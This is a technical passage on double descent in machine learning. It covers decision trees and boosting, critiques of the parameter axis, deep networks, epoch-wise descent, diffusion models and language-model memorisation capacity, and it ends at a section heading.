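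Belkin and colleagues measured the size of decision-tree models in two stages. A decision tree uses a series of questions to sort examples into groups called leaves, and predicts the average label in each leaf. The researchers first let a single tree grow more leaves until it fitted 10,000 MNIST images, and then averaged a growing number of such trees into a random forest. The error peaked near the point where the single tree fitted the images, and fell as they added trees.

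Belkin and colleagues did something similar with boosting, which adds small trees one after another, each correcting the errors left by the previous ones. They added trees until the model interpolated, then averaged several of these boosted models. They used an unusually high learning rate of 0.85 to reach interpolation quickly. At 0.1, which regularises more strongly, the double descent was less apparent.

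### The objection that the axis changes halfway

Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023), in *A U-turn on Double Descent*, object that in the tree and boosting experiments the horizontal axis measures two different things. A forest's parameter count increases up to the peak because one tree gets deeper, and past the peak because more trees are added. They repeated the experiments and varied each quantity separately. With a fixed number of trees, error plotted against the number of leaves was U-shaped or fell and levelled off. With a fixed number of leaves, adding trees never made the error rise. The double descent curve appeared only when they joined one curve to the other, and they could move or remove the peak by switching from leaves to trees earlier. Boosting gave the same result.

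For linear regression, where the number of features seems to be the only axis of complexity, Curth and colleagues prove that the minimum-norm solution makes exactly the same predictions as a two-step procedure. The first step ignores the labels and combines all the features into n new ones, the directions along which the n training inputs vary. The second fits ordinary least squares to those n directions. Past the threshold, the model therefore always fits n coefficients, and extra features only improve the directions.

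To separate the two effects, they fitted a chosen number of the strongest directions and varied the number of excess features independently. Error was U-shaped in the number of directions and fell steadily with excess features. They could move the peak, remove it or create several, and they found second descents in models that never interpolate. But regression on fewer directions than training examples is a regularised method, unlike the one that Belkin and colleagues tested. Plain minimum-norm regression, which has no ridge penalty, still produces the original peak.

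### Counting effective parameters

Curth and colleagues also propose a different horizontal axis. All these models predict with a weighted sum of the training labels, f̂(x) = Σᵢ sᵢ(x)yᵢ. If the labels contain independent noise with variance σ² and the weights are held constant, the variance of the prediction is σ²‖s(x)‖², where ‖s(x)‖² is the sum of the squared weights. For a set of m inputs x₁, …, x_m, they define the effective number of parameters as

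$$p_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\|s(x_j)\|^2$$

This equals the actual number of parameters for ordinary least squares evaluated on the training inputs, and n/k for a method that averages the labels of the k nearest training examples.

Suppose each leaf in a forest holds a single training example. One tree then copies one label for each new input, so the sum of squared weights is 1 and the effective number of parameters is n. If ten trees pick ten different examples, each label has a weight of 0.1, the sum of squares is 0.1 and the effective number falls to n/10, so adding trees has made the model simpler by this measure. On the training inputs, the effective number stays at n however many trees there are, because each example still predicts its own label. This is why Curth and colleagues argue for measuring complexity on new inputs.

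The regression example in the previous section had 100 training examples and up to 1,000 equally useful features. In that example, the measure is 100 times the amount by which the multiplier on the noise exceeds one.

| Features used | Effective parameters on new inputs | Expected test error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11 | 1.11 |
| 50 | 102 | 1.94 |
| 90 | 1,000 | 10.12 |
| 110 | 1,111 | 10.91 |
| 200 | 101 | 1.73 |
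| 500 | 25 | 1.04 |
| 1,000 | 11 | 0.91 |

The error has no second descent when plotted against the effective number of parameters, shown in the middle column. The two rise together up to the threshold and then fall together. Curth and colleagues found the same pattern in the tree, boosting and Fourier-feature experiments, where the points formed ordinary U-shaped curves. But the effective number does not determine the error. The models with 10 and 1,000 features both have about 11 effective parameters, yet the larger model's error is 18% lower because it omits no useful features.

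### The 2026 reply based on feature similarity

Allerbo and Schön (2026), in *A Rigorous, Tractable Measure of Model Complexity*, argue that the measure itself produces the folding. They prove that if the labels are pure noise with variance σ², the expected test error is exactly σ²(1 + p_eff/n), so plotting error against p_eff must give a straight line. Real labels are not pure noise, and the table shows that the error can differ at the same p_eff. But near the peak almost all of the error is variance, which p_eff measures, so their criticism is largely right there.

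Their alternative measures the model's features and ignores the fitted function. If φ(x) is the list of feature values for an input x, then the complexity is

$$\mathrm{FC}=1-\mathbb{E}_{x,x'}\left[\left(\frac{\varphi(x)^\top\varphi(x')}{\|\varphi(x)\|\,\|\varphi(x')\|}\right)^2\right]$$

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the feature lists of two random inputs. If all inputs have the same features, the model can only predict a constant, and the complexity is 0. If the feature lists are all at right angles to each other, the model's predictions can vary independently, and the complexity is 1. A ridge penalty changes the fitted function, and therefore the effective number of parameters, but not this measure.

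Allerbo and Schön prove that averaging more trees in a forest never lowers their measure of complexity, and raises it when the trees differ, whereas the effective number of parameters falls. When they reran the 2019 experiments, complexity rose with the number of Fourier features and with the two-stage size of the forest, and the test error of both models still had a second descent when plotted against their measure. They reach the same conclusion for linear regression, using the results of Hastie and colleagues.

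The results for neural networks were different. On MNIST, Allerbo and Schön kept the original switch in starting weights, and the second descent began exactly at the switch. The larger networks, which started from random weights, were less complex by the new measure than the smaller ones. Allerbo and Schön conclude that the MNIST peak may well be an artefact of the switch.

Other evidence suggests the switch is not the whole explanation. Belkin and colleagues still saw the peak when every network started from random weights. Allerbo and Schön themselves trained networks with the same random initialisation at every width to tell cats from dogs, and the error again showed double descent as the number of hidden units grew. The double descent disappeared only when they used their complexity measure instead of width, because that measure eventually fell as the networks grew. Gradient boosting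 with increasingly deep trees behaved the same way.

The network result also depends on how they adapted the measure. A network's features change during training, so they took the gradients of its output as features and averaged the complexity over training, weighting each step by how much it reduced the loss. The end of training, when complexity tends to be higher, therefore gets little weight. They also estimated the complexity from only 20 training images. Their finding supports the idea that wider networks can fit the data with simpler features, but a different way of averaging might give a different curve.

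### Choosing a model width

Plotting test error against a different measure of complexity does not change the error of any trained model. If a network with 50 hidden units has a higher test error than one with 500, the larger one is the better choice under every definition of complexity. The dispute matters more for predicting a model's error before it is trained.

The number of parameters is a poor guide to where the peak will be. Under Belkin and colleagues' rule, ImageNet, with about a million images in a thousand classes, might need a billion parameters to interpolate. Spigler and colleagues estimated that a network with one output and a common type of hidden unit needs at most about four parameters per example. But their networks needed far fewer on MNIST than on random data, and the number needed grew more slowly than the number of images. A more reliable test is whether the training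 loss reaches zero. Nakkiran and colleagues took the same approach with effective model complexity, which counts how many examples a training procedure can fit.

The effect of making a model larger also depends on what is added. In the experiments of Curth and colleagues, error was sensitive to the number of leaves, boosting rounds or fitted directions, so users have to tune these. Adding trees or excess features did no harm and made the tuning less critical. Nobody knows whether widening a neural network combines both kinds of growth, and Curth and colleagues left deep networks as an open question.

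The best width for a network can depend on how long it is trained. Advani and Saxe trained two-layer networks on 300 examples with noisy labels. When they stopped training at the best moment, the largest network they describe, with 34,430 hidden units, did well. When they trained for a very long time, the best network had only about five. With the longer training, error peaked and then fell again as width increased, but never below its first minimum. Spigler and colleagues found that early stopping helps most near the threshold and should matter less for very wide networks. They also report from later work that when one averages the predictions of several networks, the best size is close to the threshold.

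It is therefore sensible to train networks of several widths, including some well past the width at which training loss reaches zero, with the same initialisation, step sizes and stopping rule, and to compare them on held-out data. Curth and colleagues suggest that the effective number of parameters could help choose among interpolating models without held-out labels, but they tested this only on gradient boosting and call the evidence anecdotal. Their formula works for any set of inputs, so one could also apply it to a small group separately, as predictions for that group may be much noisier than the average suggests.

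## Deep double descent in ResNets, convolutional networks and transformers

Belkin and colleagues plotted double descent for neural networks with a single hidden layer and a few thousand training images. In December 2019, Nakkiran and colleagues looked for it in much deeper networks, including standard image classifiers and language transformers. They varied the width of each network, the length of training and the number of training examples. For each of these, they found a range in which increasing it made test performance worse.

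### Networks, data and training

Nakkiran and colleagues varied the width k of their ResNet18s from 1 to 64. Their five-layer convolutional networks use the same pattern of widths as the ResNets (k, 2k, 4k and 8k) in four layers, and the fifth computes a score for each class. These networks have 378k² + 152k + 10 parameters, or 1,558,026 at k = 64, where they can classify more than 90% of test images correctly. The transformers have a six-layer encoder that reads the source sentence and a six-layer decoder that writes the translation. Their size depends on the embedding dimension, the length of the list of numbers that represents each piece of a word.

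The images come from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which each have 50,000 small training photographs, in 10 and 100 classes respectively. The translation data are 160,000 sentences of TED talks in German and English, and 200,000 sentences in English and French. Some experiments used data augmentation, in which the network sees randomly shifted and mirrored copies of its training images.

The image networks trained for far longer than usual. Those using Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight, trained for 4,000 passes (epochs) through the data, or about 1.6 million steps. Those using stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which updates the weights after each small batch of examples, trained for 500,000 steps, or about 1,280 epochs. The image networks used weight decay, a penalty on large weights much like a ridge penalty, only in experiments that tested its effect. The transformers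 trained for 80,000 steps.

Label noise on the image data ranged from 0 to 20%, so at most about 10,000 of the 50,000 training labels were wrong. Most of the published curves show error against the correct test labels, but the best-known one, for ResNet18s with 15% noise, shows error against test labels with the same level of noise. With ten classes and noise level p, an error rate e on correct labels becomes p + (1 − 10p/9)e on noisy ones. A network that misclassifies 10% of images therefore has an error of about 23% on that curve.

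### Error against width

On CIFAR-10 with label noise, the test error of both the ResNets and the convolutional networks fell, rose to a peak and fell again as the width parameter k grew. The peak came at roughly the width where the network could first fit its training set.

Gamba, Englesson and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation*, repeated the experiment with 20% noise and 4,000 epochs. They found that the threshold width was 15 for plain convolutional networks and 18 for ResNet18s, well below the standard 64. In the five-layer design above, width 15 means about 87,000 parameters, or 1.7 per training image. The rule of Belkin and colleagues, one parameter per image and class, would have put the threshold at 500,000 parameters, or a width of about 36.

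The blog post *Reproducing deep double descent*, by a newcomer to machine learning, reports similar results from a much smaller replication, which trained ResNet18s of seven widths on a rented GPU. With 10% label noise, the networks of width 8 and 16 ended up worse than the one of width 4, and the network of width 64 was the best. With 20% noise, the network of width 8 did no better than the one of width 2. With clean labels, there was no double descent.

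Nakkiran and colleagues also found a plateau around the threshold, rather than a peak, in most settings on CIFAR-10 with clean labels. But they found a peak on CIFAR-100 and the translation data without adding any noise. The table condenses their summary of the experiments.

| Data and network | Added label noise | Peak against width | Peak against training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18, Adam | none | no | no |
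| CIFAR-10, ResNet18, Adam | 10–20% | yes | yes |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional, SGD | none | no | no |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional, SGD | 10–20% | yes | yes |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional, Adam | none | yes | not reported |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet18, Adam | none | yes | no |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet18, Adam | 10–20% | yes | yes |
| CIFAR-100, convolutional, SGD | none | yes | no |
| Translation, transformer, Adam | none | yes | no |

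Others have only partly confirmed the CIFAR-100 result. Gamba and colleagues found a peak in test error on CIFAR-100 with clean labels. But *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models* (2020), which also used ResNet18s, reports double descent in the test loss and none in the test error. Loss and error can differ because the loss also depends on how confident the wrong answers are.

Nakkiran and colleagues think label noise matters only because it makes the data harder to fit. They imagine replacing random wrong labels with pseudorandom ones generated by a simple but hidden rule. An ideal classifier could learn the rule and make no errors, but the networks could not, so they would show the same peak. In the regression model, omitted features have the same effect. CIFAR-100, with only 500 images per class, may be hard enough to produce a peak without label noise.

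The peak's position is stronger evidence for the role of interpolation than the peak's existence. More label noise, data augmentation and more training examples all make the training set harder to fit, and in these experiments each moved the peak towards wider networks. With augmentation, however, Gamba and colleagues saw the error peak at a somewhat smaller width than the interpolation threshold, and they noticed the same mismatch in the 2019 curves. They suspect the cause is that changing width in whole-number steps controls model size too coarsely.

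Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) point out in *Deep Double Descent (cross-posted on OpenAI blog)* that these curves rule out a general proof that if SGD works for a network of width W, it works at least as well for width W + 1. The curves also rule out the corresponding claim about n and n + 1 training examples.

### Error against training time

Test error can also fall, rise and fall again as a single wide network trains. In a large ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10 with 20% label noise, it rose as the network began to fit the wrong labels and fell again once the network had fitted nearly all of them. Medium-width networks, which could only just fit the training data by the end, had a U-shaped error curve and did best when training stopped early. The smallest networks' error fell throughout training.

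Double descent appeared with Adam, SGD and SGD with momentum, and with three step-size schedules. Nakkiran and colleagues conclude that stopping when test error starts to rise can be a mistake, since with 10% label noise the final error was sometimes below the first minimum. The small replication had a similar result at 10% noise, where the error of its wider networks rose around epochs 100 to 300 and later fell below its earlier minimum. At 20% noise, the error of its large networks never returned to its earlier minimum.

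The last column of the table limits the claim. Wherever Nakkiran and colleagues reported on clean labels, they found no peak over training time.

### Error against sample size

Adding training examples lowers the overall curve of error against width and shifts its peak to the right, because a larger dataset takes a larger network to fit. A network that is past the peak with a small dataset can therefore be at the peak with a larger one.

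Because of these two effects, transformers of some middle sizes did worse at translating German into English when trained on more data, with a higher test loss after training on 18,000 sentences than on 4,000. For convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, the effects roughly cancelled over a range of widths, where four times as many images gave no improvement. Smaller and larger networks did benefit from the extra images.

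The regression formula from earlier gives the same behaviour. In that example, a model with 200 of the 1,000 features has an expected error of 1.73 with 100 training examples. With 190 examples, the model is almost at its threshold and the error rises to 17.9. With 400 examples, the error is 1.62, slightly lower than with 100. It falls clearly only with far more data, reaching 1.01 at 1,000 examples.

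### Effective model complexity

Width, training time and sample size seem unrelated, but all three affect whether a network can fit its training set. Nakkiran and colleagues combine them in one quantity. Let T be a training procedure, which includes the architecture, the optimiser and the number of steps, and let D be the distribution of the data. The effective model complexity is the largest number of examples on which the procedure reaches, on average, a training error of at most ε:

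$$\mathrm{EMC}_{D,\varepsilon}(T)=\max\left\{\,n:\ \mathbb{E}_{S\sim D^n}\big[\mathrm{Error}_S(T(S))\big]\le\varepsilon\right\}$$

In linear regression with p features, this is p when ε is close to zero. For a neural network, it grows with training time. Suppose a network can fit 20,000 images after 50 epochs and 80,000 after 1,000. On a training set of 50,000 images, it starts underparameterised in this sense and crosses the threshold during training, although its number of weights never changes.

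Under the generalised double descent hypothesis, any change to the training procedure that raises its effective model complexity will lower the test error if that complexity is sufficiently smaller or sufficiently larger than n, the number of training samples. If the complexity is about equal to n, such a change may lower or raise the test error.

Nakkiran and colleagues admit that their hypothesis is informal. They have no principled reason for setting ε to 0.1, and they do not define "sufficiently" smaller or larger. They also do not know what determines the width of the critical region between the two, except that it depends on the data and the training procedure. This makes the hypothesis difficult to refute, because a defender can always say that a network whose error rises with size is still in the critical region.

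A further problem is that, with a tolerance of 0.1, the definition marks different stages of memorisation at different noise levels. With 10% label noise, a network that learns every correct label and memorises none of the wrong ones has a training error of 10%, so it already counts as fitting the data. With 20% noise, it would also have to memorise half of the wrong labels.

Shwartz-Ziv, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Just How Flexible are Neural Networks in Practice?*, measured the quantity with a stricter test. They trained each network on growing samples until it could no longer classify every training example correctly, and retried failures with three more random starts. They also checked that training had reached a minimum of the loss, so that no network failed because training stopped too soon. Relaxing the required training accuracy from 100% to 98% made little difference.

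Networks usually fitted far fewer examples than they had parameters. Convolutional networks were an exception and could fit more correctly labelled images than they had parameters, but their capacity dropped sharply with random labels. This drop supports making the capacity measure depend on the labels, and explains why label noise moves the peak. Older measures, such as the VC dimension, ignore the task's labels and the length of training, so they cannot predict where the peak will be.

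### Early stopping, weight decay and ensembles

Most of these peaks disappear under optimal early stopping, which ends training at the epoch with the lowest error. This fits the hypothesis, because a network that stops early never reaches zero training error. Nakkiran and colleagues found that more data always helped the transformers under optimal early stopping. They did find one peak against width that remained, for ResNet18s on CIFAR-100 with clean labels. In practice, practitioners have to estimate the optimal epoch from held-out data.

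In a ResNet18 of fixed size, test error rose and fell as weight decay varied from 0 to 0.1, much as it does with width. An intermediate amount of weight decay can therefore give higher test error than a smaller or larger amount, although in regression a well-tuned penalty removes the peak.

Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, argue that double descent is an edge case because practitioners normally use early stopping and regularisation, and so rarely encounter the peak. They see little value in explaining it for its own sake, but think it is useful for testing broader theories of why networks generalise.

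Nakkiran and colleagues trained five ResNet18s at each width and had them vote on each test image. Voting reduced test error most near the interpolation threshold, which suggests that the peak there is mostly variance, meaning large errors that differ from one network to the next.

The experiment somewhat overstates the benefit a user could expect. Each of the five networks had its own independent draw of wrong labels at a noise level of 15%. The chance that a given image has a wrong label in three or more of the five training sets is only about 2.7%, so the vote averages out the label noise as well as the randomness of training. A user with one noisy dataset could average out only the randomness of training.

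### Explanations for networks of finite width

Nakkiran and colleagues left open the question of why double descent occurs in deep networks. They suggested informally that only one solution fits the training data at the interpolation threshold, while many fit beyond it, but this explanation has solid support only for linear models.

Gamba and colleagues tested whether wider networks fit the training data more smoothly. They measured how fast the loss changes when the pixels of each training image change slightly, then repeated the measurement along paths of increasingly altered copies of the image. Around both correctly and wrongly labelled images, this sensitivity peaked at the interpolation threshold and then fell as the networks grew.

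The wide networks confidently predicted the wrong label over a large region around each mislabelled image. This differs from the standard picture of harmless overfitting in regression with many features, which is a smooth curve with a narrow spike at each noisy point. Average test error fell with width because the fit improved around correctly labelled images, which were the majority.

Singh, Lucchi and colleagues (2022), in *Phenomenology of Double Descent in Finite-Width Neural Networks*, looked at the training loss as a function of the weights. Its second derivatives form a matrix, the Hessian, whose eigenvalues measure how sharply the loss curves in different directions. For a network with one output, they derived a lower bound on the test loss at the end of training:

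$$\text{test loss}\ \ge\ \tilde L+\frac{1}{n+1}\cdot\frac{\alpha\,\sigma_{\min}^2\,\mu}{\lambda_{\min}}$$

Here L̃ is close to the training loss, and λ_min is the smallest non-zero eigenvalue of the Hessian. In the numerator, α is the probability that the network does not fit a new example perfectly, σ²_min measures its minimum error on such examples, and μ describes how its output responds to its weights. As λ_min approaches zero, the bound goes to infinity. In linear regression with half the squared error as the loss, the eigenvalues are s²/n, where s is a singular value of the data matrix, so dividing by λ_min gives the same 1/s² factor that produces the peak there.

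The experiments agree with the bound. In small two- and three-layer networks trained on a reduced version of MNIST, the smallest non-zero eigenvalue dropped towards zero at the sizes where the test loss peaked. The bound also accounts for the effects of label noise and regularisation. Label noise raises σ²_min and with it the peak, while regularisation adds a constant to λ_min, which stops the fraction from growing without limit.

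The location of the peak depended on the loss function. With squared error and K classes, the peak appeared at about Kn parameters. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, it appeared at about n parameters, which is closer to the 1.7 parameters per image estimated above for convolutional networks. The entire Hessian was close to zero at the cross-entropy peak. The test loss diverged there, while the test error had only a slight bump.

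The proof assumes that the smallest eigenvalue of a related matrix changes little between the start and end of training. Singh and colleagues could check this only in small networks, because the computation needed to find all the eigenvalues grows with the cube of the number of parameters. The result is also only a lower bound on the test loss, so it proves that there is a peak where the bound goes to infinity, but not that the test loss falls afterwards.

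*The Mathematical Theory of Double Descent as Shrinkage, not Overfitting* (2025) derives a bound on the error of multilayer networks that has a double descent shape and holds at finite sample sizes. The bound applies to networks trained with a penalty on the path norm, which measures the total strength of all the routes from input to output. Ordinary training has no such penalty, though there is evidence that SGD keeps this norm small in two-layer networks.

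Another approach counts how many directions in the space of weights the data actually determine. *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models* calls this the effective dimensionality and computes it from the Hessian's eigenvalues λᵢ and a constant z:

$$N_{\mathrm{eff}}=\sum_i\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i+z}$$

Effective dimensionality is a sum over the directions in a network's parameter space, in which a direction counts as almost one if the loss curves sharply along it and almost zero if the loss is flat. For ResNet18s of different widths, effective dimensionality rose and fell together with the test error. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* shows the same pattern for a linear model and interprets it as a sign that wider networks find simpler solutions. The correlation does not explain why training finds these simpler solutions.

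### Peaks over training time and features learned at different speeds

The peak in test error over training time is harder to explain, because the network stays the same size. If test error peaks at the threshold because only one solution fits the training data, it is not obvious why training the same network for longer would reduce it. *Multi-scale Feature Learning Dynamics* (2021) instead proposes that a network learns some features faster than others, and can overfit the fast ones before it has learned the slow ones.

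A simple calculation shows how this works. In linear regression trained by gradient descent, let a group of features g carry an amount A_g of the signal, learn at a rate r_g and eventually pick up an amount N_g of error from label noise. Without the irreducible noise, the test error at time t is

$$E(t)=\sum_g\left[A_g\,e^{-2r_gt}+N_g\left(1-e^{-r_gt}\right)^2\right]$$

The first term is signal the model has not yet learned, and the second is noise it has already fitted. For example, a fast group could have A = 1, N = 1 and r = 1, and a slow group could have A = 2, N = 0.1 and r = 0.01.

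| Time | Error from fast features | Error from slow features | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 |
| 0.7 | 0.50 | 1.97 | 2.47 |
| 4 | 0.96 | 1.85 | 2.81 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 1.10 |

The total error falls, rises and falls again, even though no group has double descent by itself. Without the slow group, the curve would be an ordinary U. The timing of the peak depends on each group's signal, noise and learning rate, and the interpolation threshold does not appear in the formula.

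*When and how epochwise double descent happens* (2021) eliminated the peak in test error in real networks, either by removing the slow-to-learn features from the data or by solving exactly for the weights of the last layer. *Towards Understanding Epoch-wise Double descent in Two-layer Linear Neural Networks* (2024) extends the theory from one linear layer to two. The total error is still a sum of overlapping curves, but the second layer adds another way for a peak to arise.

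In *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data*, Kubo, Uda and Iida (2026) trained fully connected networks with three, five and seven layers on CIFAR-10 with 30% label noise. For the first 100 epochs, the seven-layer network learned only the correctly labelled images. It then began to fit the wrong labels, and its test loss rose until about epoch 7,000, then fell. The network's internal signals for correctly and wrongly labelled images of the same class became more distinct, especially in the later layers.

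The other two networks fitted both kinds of label just as well but had no second descent, even after a million epochs. Fitting all the labels is evidently not enough to produce one. The three-layer network has about 3.7 million weights for 50,000 images, so it is far past the threshold by parameter count. However, Kubo and colleagues did not measure effective model complexity, so under the 2019 hypothesis the smaller networks could still be in the critical region.

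In *Two Speeds of Learning*, Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026) fitted a new linear classifier to the representation that each network feeds into its last layer, then compared its accuracy with the network's own. The new classifier did better on correct labels, so the network's last layer was using the representation poorly. The representation also got worse while test accuracy was falling. Both problems disappeared, along with the double descent, when they removed the label noise. They conclude that the peak came from the unusual training recipe.

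That conclusion fits the 2019 image experiments but is too strong as a general rule. In *A Two-Phase Perspective on Deep Learning Dynamics*, de Mello Koch and Ghosh (2025) trained small transformers on division modulo 96 and on combining permutations of five objects. All the labels in these tasks are correct, yet the test error still rose and then fell a second time. In the division task, the training error vanished after about 5,000 steps, but the network generalised fully only after about 100,000, a delay researchers call grokking. The training sets covered about half of all possible questions or fewer, which makes this setting very different from ordinary image or language data.

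### Where a larger network still does worse

The overparameterised part of the hypothesis predicts that, far enough past the threshold, more width always helps. *Investigating the Impact of Model Width and Density on Generalization* (2024) reports a counterexample. When label noise is high enough relative to the number of training examples, the test loss rises again at large widths, and a network of intermediate width is best. This rise comes after the second descent, so experiments that stop there would miss it.

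The benefit of width also depends on how the network is trained. In experiments from *Sublinearly Structured Deep Neural Networks Achieve Feature Learning Consistency for Compositional Functions* (2026), networks with one hidden layer of 4,000 to 8,000 units fitted part of MNIST perfectly but had very large test errors. Training a network of 5,000 units with a learning rate of 0.01 for 4,000 epochs brought the test error down and restored the second descent. The 5,000-unit network had the same number of parameters and zero training error under both training setups.

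Gamba and colleagues showed that the second descent can also be missing for part of the data. They chose 20 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100 at random and gave wrong labels to 80% of the training images in those classes. Wider networks still fitted all the training images more smoothly. Test error had the usual peak and second descent on the 80 untouched classes, but no second descent on the 20 corrupted ones. Smoothness helps around correctly labelled images, but it spreads the wrong label around mislabelled ones. Gamba and colleagues warn that this could do serious harm when the training set is imbalanced or the population changes.

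## Double descent in diffusion models and language models

Image generators and language models learn by making predictions about their training data, so they too can have an interpolation threshold. Both usually train below it, image generators because training combines every picture with many random noise patterns, and language models because they have so much text.

### Training a network to remove noise

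A diffusion model generates an image by starting from random noise and removing it in small steps. To train one, researchers take a real image x, add noise, and have a network predict the noise. At noise level t, the noisy image is

$$x_t=e^{-t}x+\sqrt{1-e^{-2t}}\,\xi$$

where ξ holds one standard normal random number per pixel. The loss is the mean squared difference between ξ and the network's prediction. At t = 0.01 the noise on each pixel has a standard deviation of about 0.14, and as t grows it gradually replaces the picture.

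Diffusion models are normally trained with new noise each time an image is used, so n images used m times each provide nm different examples. Each example contains d numbers to predict, one per pixel. Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues (2026), in *Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models*, put m at about 2,000 for two well-known image models. In their own experiments, they drew m noise patterns per image in advance and reused them throughout training, so that a large enough network could fit all nm examples exactly.

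### The peak moves with images and noise draws

Urfin and colleagues first solved a random-features model that learns from normally distributed vectors instead of images. It has p random features and d outputs, so training adjusts pd weights to match nmd numbers, where n is the number of training vectors and m is the number of noise draws per vector. The interpolation threshold is therefore p = nm, and test loss peaks there. With one noise draw per vector, this is the usual regression threshold, p = n.

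With n training images and m noise draws per image, test loss falls until the model size p reaches about n, whatever the value of m. It then rises until it peaks at p = nm. With 16 draws per image, the loss rises over a 16-fold range of model sizes.

They then trained U-Nets, the convolutional networks that many diffusion models use, on 2,048 portraits from CelebA. They converted the portraits to greyscale, shrank them to 32 × 32 pixels and set m = 8. The networks ranged from about 29,000 to about 240 million parameters, and each trained for two million steps. Here nmd is 2,048 × 8 × 1,024, or about 16.8 million, and the test loss peaked at roughly that number of parameters. With more images or more noise draws, the peak moved to larger networks.

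According to the paper, this count is unlikely to locate the peak in general, because the noisy copies of one image are strongly correlated and a convolutional network reuses its weights across the image.

As m grows to infinity, so does the threshold, and the peak disappears. The test loss of the random-features model then has a single minimum, below p = n, and rises as the model grows further. Real training is close to this limit. For the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10 with 2,000 noise draws per image, the threshold p = nmd would be about 300 billion parameters. Urfin and colleagues use the threshold's dependence on m to reconcile earlier results. George, Veiga and Macris found a peak in the random-features model with one noise draw and none with infinitely many. Marion and Wu, who drew fresh noise at every step, found no peak in the test loss of U-Nets of different sizes.

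### Malign overfitting

In the image classifiers in the previous section, the second descent often made large networks the best. In the diffusion experiments with several noise draws, the test loss fell after the peak but levelled off above its first minimum. This final level was highest when there was little noise to remove. Urfin and colleagues call this malign overfitting, in contrast to the benign overfitting seen in regression.

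To explain it, they also measured the loss on the training images with fresh noise. This loss became very small in large networks, so those networks had generalised well to new noise, but only on the training images. The best possible predictor for this task assumes that every clean image is one of the n training images.

Suppose an "image" is a single pixel whose true value can be anything from 0 to 10, and the training set contains only the values 2 and 8. The network receives a noisy value of 7, where the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5. (The example ignores the factor e^(−t).) The best guess for the clean pixel is 7 given the true range of values, but 8 given only the training set, because 2 is too far away. A network that learns the second rule pulls each noisy image towards a training image, so it tends to copy its training set when it generates images.

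The expected test loss splits into the same parts as in regression:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{test loss}]=C_t+\Delta_t\left(\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}\right),\qquad \Delta_t=1-e^{-2t}$$

C_t is the part of the error that no network can remove, because the noise can't be fully recovered from a noisy image. As in regression, the variance peaks near the threshold and then falls, which causes the second descent. But the bias starts to grow at around p = n and never returns to its minimum, because larger networks get closer to the rule that copies the training images. Some variance also remains, because this rule depends on which images are in the training set.

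Repeated noise draws turn benign overfitting malign. With one noise draw per training example (m = 1), the random-features model's test loss fell after the peak to below its earlier minimum. With two, overfitting was already visibly harmful. The cause is training's bias towards smooth solutions, which helps in regression. The smoother fits that Gamba and colleagues found around mislabelled images did similar harm in classifiers.

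### Early stopping makes larger diffusion models better

With the best ridge penalty for each size, the random-features model's test loss fell steadily as p grew. U-Nets behaved the same way if training stopped at the lowest test loss. The peak disappeared, and large networks with early stopping beat every small network trained to the end. With early stopping, extra noise draws also helped, though with 16,384 training images the gain levelled off at about 16 draws per image.

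Earlier work explains why early stopping is practical. The time a network needs to learn to generate good images does not depend on the number of training images, n, but the time until it starts to copy those images grows in proportion to n. A larger dataset therefore leaves more time to stop.

Training time and width also interact, as one would expect from Nakkiran and colleagues' concept of effective model complexity. Longer training moved the peak towards narrower U-Nets. In the widest ones, the test loss fell, rose and fell again during training.

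The usual measure of image quality, the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), compares the statistics of generated and real images, and lower is better. The FID of the early-stopped networks still peaked as network size increased. At about 1.8 million parameters, the size where the FID first got worse, it kept improving during training long after the test loss had reached its minimum. Urfin and colleagues conjecture that stopping at the best FID would remove the peak. However, FID is a poor guide to memorisation, because a model that copied its training set exactly would get a good score.

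The U-Net evidence comes from one dataset of small greyscale portraits, and from networks much smaller than commercial image generators.

### Tokens and parameters in language models

A language model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the text before it. To interpolate its training text, it would have to predict every token with near certainty, which means memorising whatever it cannot predict from general patterns.

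In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on random strings, which have no patterns to learn, and calculated how many bits of the strings each model retained. Each string had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, or 704 bits. A model with 6.86 million parameters retained about 25 million bits, equivalent to about 35,000 strings. Across models, capacity was about 3.6 bits per parameter.

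The table applies this figure to three large models. Two are described in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report by the Chinese company DeepSeek. The third is Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, which Morris and colleagues cite. The last column is based on the generous assumption that only one bit per token is unpredictable.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Unpredictable text relative to storage capacity |
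|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 33 trillion | 21 | 6 times |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion | 32 trillion | 113 | 31 times |
| Llama 3, 8B | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 1,875 | 520 times |

None of these models could come close to storing its training text. The comparison is rough because Morris and colleagues measured capacity in models with at most 20 million parameters, and because the DeepSeek models use only some of their parameters for each token (49 billion in V4-Pro).

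Capacity is only part of the reason. DeepSeek's corpus contains more than 32 trillion tokens, so training made about one pass over it on average. In a single pass, each new batch is text the model has not yet trained on, so the training loss is effectively a test loss. It cannot reach zero because the next word is rarely certain.

A language model may see its training text about once on average, but some passages can still repeat. The open corpus behind *SwaFlow* (2026), a suite of experimental language models, holds 6.35 trillion tokens, and no source in it repeats during a run of 4 trillion. About 14% of its web documents still contain passages that a deduplication tool had marked for removal, but those passages make up only 1.6% of the text.

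### Scaling laws describe a different fall in loss

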